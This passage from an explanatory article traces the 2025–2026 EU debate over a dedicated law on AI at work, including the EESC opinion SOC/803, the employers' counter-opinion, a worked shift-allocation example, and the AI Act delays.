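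Oversight also depends on employees who may be afraid to use their authority. As *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law* sets out, an employer may direct, monitor and discipline its staff, including the recruiter who is supposed to overrule the software. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, which analysed a leaked version of the draft, had already criticised it for not mentioning supervisors' fear of negative consequences. The final Act gives these supervisors no specific protection, but the EU's 2024 directive on platform work protects people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal and discipline for doing that job.

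The legislators did almost nothing to address her objection to self-certification. Under Article 43, providers of employment systems still assess their own compliance, without an independent body. Article 6(3) also lets a provider decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. industriAll Europe sees a loophole in the test for what counts as high-risk.

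The exemption is narrow for recruitment because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and software that ranks applicants by their personal data normally profiles them. The exemption is more likely to cover a program that only sorts applications by date or converts them into one format. The provider must document its reasons, but it makes the first judgement on whether its system is exempt.

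The Act does not include her proposed ban on systems that nobody can explain or successfully audit. A provider must give the employer enough information to interpret and use a high-risk system properly, but, as Chagny points out, this does not require revealing the system's inner workings. The Parliament had wanted all deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but Article 27 requires this only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A town council that recruits with AI must therefore assess the effects on applicants' rights, while a private warehouse company usually does not have to, though it may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

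Chagny explains that the Act has so little on labour relations because it is based mainly on the EU's power over the single market rather than over social policy, and because its purpose is to encourage the use of AI by controlling the risks. Wenckebach, a German labour lawyer, criticises the drafters for apparently not considering co-determination, under which an employer needs the agreement of workers' representatives for certain decisions. Co-determination would have come closer to the veto that CFDT Orange wanted.

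Article 2(11) does allow member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do so. A government could therefore require consultation, independent audits of workplace AI or even the agreement of a works council. But workers benefit only if governments use this freedom. The GDPR has allowed more specific rules on employees' data since 2018, and Chagny reports that this provision has gone unused in almost every member state.

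## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over a further EU law on AI at work

On 22 January 2025, Salis-Madinier took a list of demands to the EESC plenary. The first concerned Article 88 of the GDPR, which almost no government has used. She was rapporteur for SOC/803, an opinion in which the Committee asked for a separate EU law on AI at work. Her opinions of 2018 and 2019 had not asked for one.

The Workers' Group had first proposed an opinion on how trade unions could limit the harm AI does to workers. Poland, which held the Council presidency in early 2025, requested advice on AI's potential as well as its risks, and the Committee merged the two. According to the EESC's *Record of the Proceedings* (2025), Salis-Madinier told the plenary that the preparation had involved about 40 experts and two foresight workshops, in which participants think through possible futures.

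The Committee wanted the new law to do six things, which the EESC's *Pro-worker AI* lists:

1. make Article 88, on more specific rules for employees' data, enforceable;
2. extend to all workers the platform work directive's rules on algorithmic management, meaning software that allocates, monitors, evaluates or disciplines work;
3. strengthen the 2002 directive on information and consultation when an employer introduces a high-risk system, and give explicit guidance on the 1989 health and safety directive;
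4. give workers' representatives the employer's data protection impact assessments, as platforms must already do;
5. require providers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before anyone deploys a high-risk system;
6. set clear guidelines for testing AI in real conditions and in "sandboxes", where companies develop systems under an authority's supervision.

The Committee also asked for public training programmes and for swift application of Article 4 of the AI Act, which requires employers to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough.

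Two of the six demands raise problems. Article 88 only permits governments to make stricter rules, so there is little to enforce unless a new law requires governments to make them. A provider that assesses its own product has the same conflict of interest as in self-certification, which Salis-Madinier had objected to. The provider knows the system best, and one assessment could serve all its customers, but the provider cannot foresee how each employer will use the software.

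### What would change for a shift-allocation system

Suppose a retailer with 300 employees in one member state buys software to assign shifts. The software forecasts how busy each shop will be and lets employees with the fewest absences choose first, much as Deliveroo's did with its riders. It probably counts as high-risk because it allocates work according to people's behaviour.

The table compares the retailer's duties under EU law with the Committee's demands. It includes AI Act duties that do not apply yet and is based on the assumption that the EU would extend the platform rules unchanged.

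| | Present EU law | What SOC/803 would add |
|---|---|---|
| Informing staff | The retailer tells staff and their representatives before using the system (AI Act) and explains how it uses personal data (GDPR) | Employees can ask for an explanation of individual decisions under the platform rules |
| Consulting representatives | Compulsory if the software is likely to change work organisation substantially (2002 directive), and on health and safety effects (1989 directive) | Stronger duties for high-risk systems |
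| Data protection assessment | The retailer probably has to write one and seek staff views "where appropriate", but need not hand it over | Representatives receive it |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Most private employers need none | The provider writes one before deployment |
| Human review | Available mainly for fully automated decisions with serious effects | Also available for decisions that software only supports |

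The data protection assessment could be especially useful to the representatives because it should show which absences the software counts. If these include sick leave, the representatives could ask the retailer to exclude it before the first rota appears. At present, they may find out only from colleagues who are repeatedly given Sunday evening shifts.

The retailer could most easily dispute its duty to consult. The 2002 directive already requires employers to consult with a view to reaching an agreement, but the retailer could say that the software only replaces a manager's spreadsheet and changes nothing substantial. A duty to consult tied to high-risk status would make that argument harder.

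If the software ignored absences and used only employees' availability and expected customer numbers, it would probably not be high-risk, so the stronger consultation duty and the provider's assessment would not apply. The platform rules still could, because they cover automated systems with or without AI. The second demand would therefore probably change more for ordinary employees than the other five would. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe the same gap in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. They write that the platform directive, the AI Act and the GDPR all protect workers, but that none of them covers every management tool in conventional employment.

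SOC/803 would add less in France, where employers must already consult the works council, as the union Solidaires reminds representatives in its guide to AI. Salis-Madinier used such national differences to argue for EU law. According to the EESC, she said the EU should close the loopholes to avoid a patchwork of national rules. But even if the EU met all six demands, the retailer could go ahead over its representatives' objections.

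### The employers' counter-opinion

The EESC's *Amendments* (2025) includes a text that twenty-two members proposed as a replacement for the whole opinion. They began with Europe's economic weakness. Between the pandemic and mid-2024, output per hour rose by 0.9% in the euro area and by 6.7% in the United States. Only 8% of EU companies used AI in 2023, although 30.4% of large ones did.

The employers expected workers to benefit too. They cited an OECD survey in which about four in five AI users in finance and manufacturing said AI had improved their performance, while 8% said AI had worsened it. They added that AI could take over dangerous tasks, predict equipment failures and detect fatigue. They acknowledged fears of more intense work, closer monitoring and loss of autonomy, and wanted employers and unions to deal with these through social dialogue.

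They argued that existing laws were sufficient. They counted 116 pieces of legislation in the EU's digital agenda and named those that mattered most at work, including the GDPR, the AI Act, and the directives on consultation, equal treatment, and health and safety. They noted that companies that breach the AI Act's high-risk duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and that governments may add stricter protection for workers. They wanted the EU to enforce these laws before writing more. They argued that new duties would burden small companies in particular, discourage investment in AI, and contradict the Commission's promise to cut reporting requirements by 25%.

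They objected especially to using the platform directive as a model, because legislators had designed its rules for platforms. The distinction has some basis, since a delivery rider may deal only with an app, while a shop assistant usually has a manager who can swap a shift. But the retailer's software would penalise absences much as Deliveroo's did, and the manager can help only if head office lets managers change the rota.

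The figure of 116 laws is weak evidence because it covers the whole digital agenda, including cybersecurity. The employers also overstated the GDPR's protection when they wrote that Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions in employment. The article allows exceptions, for example where a decision is necessary for a contract. Their argument about timing is better, because hardly any of the AI Act applied in January 2025 and nobody could know how well it would protect workers.

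They offered less evidence that new duties would slow adoption. Europe's productivity gap cannot be the result of rules that do not exist yet. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. The sample is small and the experiment did not test a legal duty to consult, but the result counts against the idea that productivity and job quality conflict.

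### The debate and the votes

Salis-Madinier opened the debate by saying that workers could help shape AI's effects. As examples of the risks, she mentioned machines that hire and fire without human supervision, and Amazon's recruitment software. According to the record, she said the software systematically excluded women. This is a stronger claim than the one in her guide, which says the tool marked down women's CVs.

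Several members found the opinion too fearful. Christa Schweng thought it presented regulation as the only solution. Mira-Maria Danisman pointed out that there was little data on AI in European workplaces, especially in small companies, and wanted policy to be based on facts. Salis-Madinier replied that the opinion took account of real conditions as well as concerns.

Sophia Reisecker gave the fullest answer to the employers. She said that they offered no concrete solutions to workers' concerns and praised social dialogue without giving practical examples. In her view, a lack of investment, not regulation, held back innovation in Europe. Giulia Barbucci added that a uniform legal framework would give clear guarantees to companies as well as workers. This argument is stronger for a retailer with shops in several countries than for one with a single shop.

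Both sides invoked the human-in-command principle. The employers wrote that AI "must always follow the human in command principle" and that the EU's AI legislation already followed it. On this reading, the retailer complies if a competent manager can overrule the software, and the company decides whether to buy it at all, under its own "responsible and ethical approaches", as the employers called them.

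The Committee's wording in SOC/803, that humans should "remain in control in all human-machine interactions", does not go much further than the employers' text. The two texts differ on the procedure before deployment. Both sides wanted social dialogue, but the Committee wanted EU law to guarantee workers' representatives more information and a stronger say before an employer introduces a system, while the employers would have relied on existing duties and national practice. Neither side proposed that workers should share the final decision, so under both texts management would still largely decide if, when and how to use AI, which is the second part of Muller's principle.

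Salis-Madinier told the plenary that she had accepted amendments and proposed compromises, but that a counter-opinion had still been unavoidable. Members rejected the counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, and then adopted the opinion by 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions. At least nine members who had supported the counter-opinion did not vote against the opinion. The Committee appended the counter-opinion to the adopted text because it won more than a quarter of the votes.

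Her 2018 and 2019 opinions had each received only one vote against, but they had asked for less than SOC/803, which would have given employers new legal duties. After the AI Act, employers could also argue that the EU already had a law on AI, which they could not do in 2019.

### From the Paris summit to Parliament's resolution

On 23 January, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights and jobs, told the EESC that she was determined to push for new legislation on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work*. Her mission letter, quoted with regret in the counter-opinion, had already asked for an initiative on algorithmic management and possibly a law on AI in the workplace, so the idea did not come from SOC/803. The Commission later sent the Committee a written reply, which the EESC's *SOC/803 Follow-up from the Commission* lists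 under her name.

Salis-Madinier presented her case again on 10 February at a conference in Paris held alongside the AI Action Summit, and moderated one of the summit's workshops. The EESC quoted her as saying, "We want machines to complement and empower humans, not replace them." She called stronger social dialogue a "gamechanger" and asked for an international commitment to prevent discrimination. These remarks, made in her own name, are milder than SOC/803 and do not mention a new law. Isabel Yglesias Julià restated the employers' view that the existing legal framework was enough.

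In its March 2025 resolution *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit*, the European trade union confederation ETUC called for employers to have a duty to involve unions in decisions about AI, with the possibility of a negotiated solution. It also condemned the Commission's plan to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability. Clear liability rules had been the EESC's firmest demand in 2019, so on that point the EU was moving away from Salis-Madinier's earlier opinion. CESI, another trade union confederation, also wanted a directive that would extend the platform safeguards to all workers.

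The European Parliament, which can ask the Commission to propose a law, took up the subject in a report by Andrzej Buła, a Polish centre-right member. On 11 December 2025, employers' organisations urged MEPs to reject the report's legislative annex. They argued in DigitalEurope's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025), much as the counter-opinion had, that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already formed a comprehensive framework.

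Parliament adopted the report that month by a large majority, according to industriAll Europe. The report's recommendations would require employers who use algorithmic management to protect workers from accidents, psychosocial risks and excessive pressure, according to Parliament's summary. Protection would have to at least match existing EU law, including the platform directive. A draft of the report cites SOC/803, but this does not show that the opinion influenced the result.

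Unions wanted a directive, but according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), Parliament did not specify the form of the law. In its reply of 10 March 2026, the Commission repeated its commitment to respond with a legislative act, pending the outcome of its consultation of the social partners. But it also wrote that any EU action should focus on enforcing existing protections and add "targeted complementary measures" only where necessary. The commitment to legislate would please the unions and the focus on enforcement would please the employers. A parliamentary source called the letter "real doublespeak".

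### A delayed AI Act and the Quality Jobs Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, the rules that employers wanted enforced first. These duties had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. For systems used in employment, the Commission proposed that they apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that in May 2026 the simplification law also removed machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery rules. They give the example of a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. Without a record of the failure, neither the driver nor a safety representative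 can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

The delay weakens the employers' case for waiting, because the EU cannot learn from enforcing duties that do not yet apply. IndustriAll Europe argued that the simplification law threatened the AI Act's few references to the workplace and made a dedicated law more necessary. Employers could answer that companies still unsure how to comply with the AI Act should not have to prepare for another law.

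The EESC returned to the subject at its plenary of 18 and 19 March 2026 with an exploratory opinion, meaning one requested by an EU institution or the Council presidency. According to the EESC (2026), members set out a roadmap for using AI and algorithmic management to strengthen workers' rights and job quality, with attention to gender, age and disability. The opinion was the Committee's position, and nothing links it to Salis-Madinier personally.

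Her union, the CFDT, joined ETUC in asking for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. The demand appears in *Numérique et intelligence artificielle* (2026), a CFDT briefing on the resolution for its congress in Bordeaux. The CFDT describes itself there as "techno-lucide", neither for nor against technology as such, and wants technological choices to be "de véritables choix démocratiques au travail" (genuine democratic choices at work). This aim is closer to the second part of Muller's principle than anything in SOC/803's list of demands, but a directive would still need a rule for who makes the choice if management and staff disagree.

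A new law would probably come through the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act, which is to cover several subjects. The use of AI and algorithms in personnel management is one of its most important chapters, according to money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026). The Commission opened a second round of consultation with employers and unions in July 2026. In November, Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, feared that the political climate would weaken the rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

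On 30 November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for the Act in early December. They wanted the Act to require risk assessments and independent human review, ban intrusive surveillance, and keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also argued that consultation was not enough, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. They wanted collective bargaining to cover both the design and the introduction of such systems.
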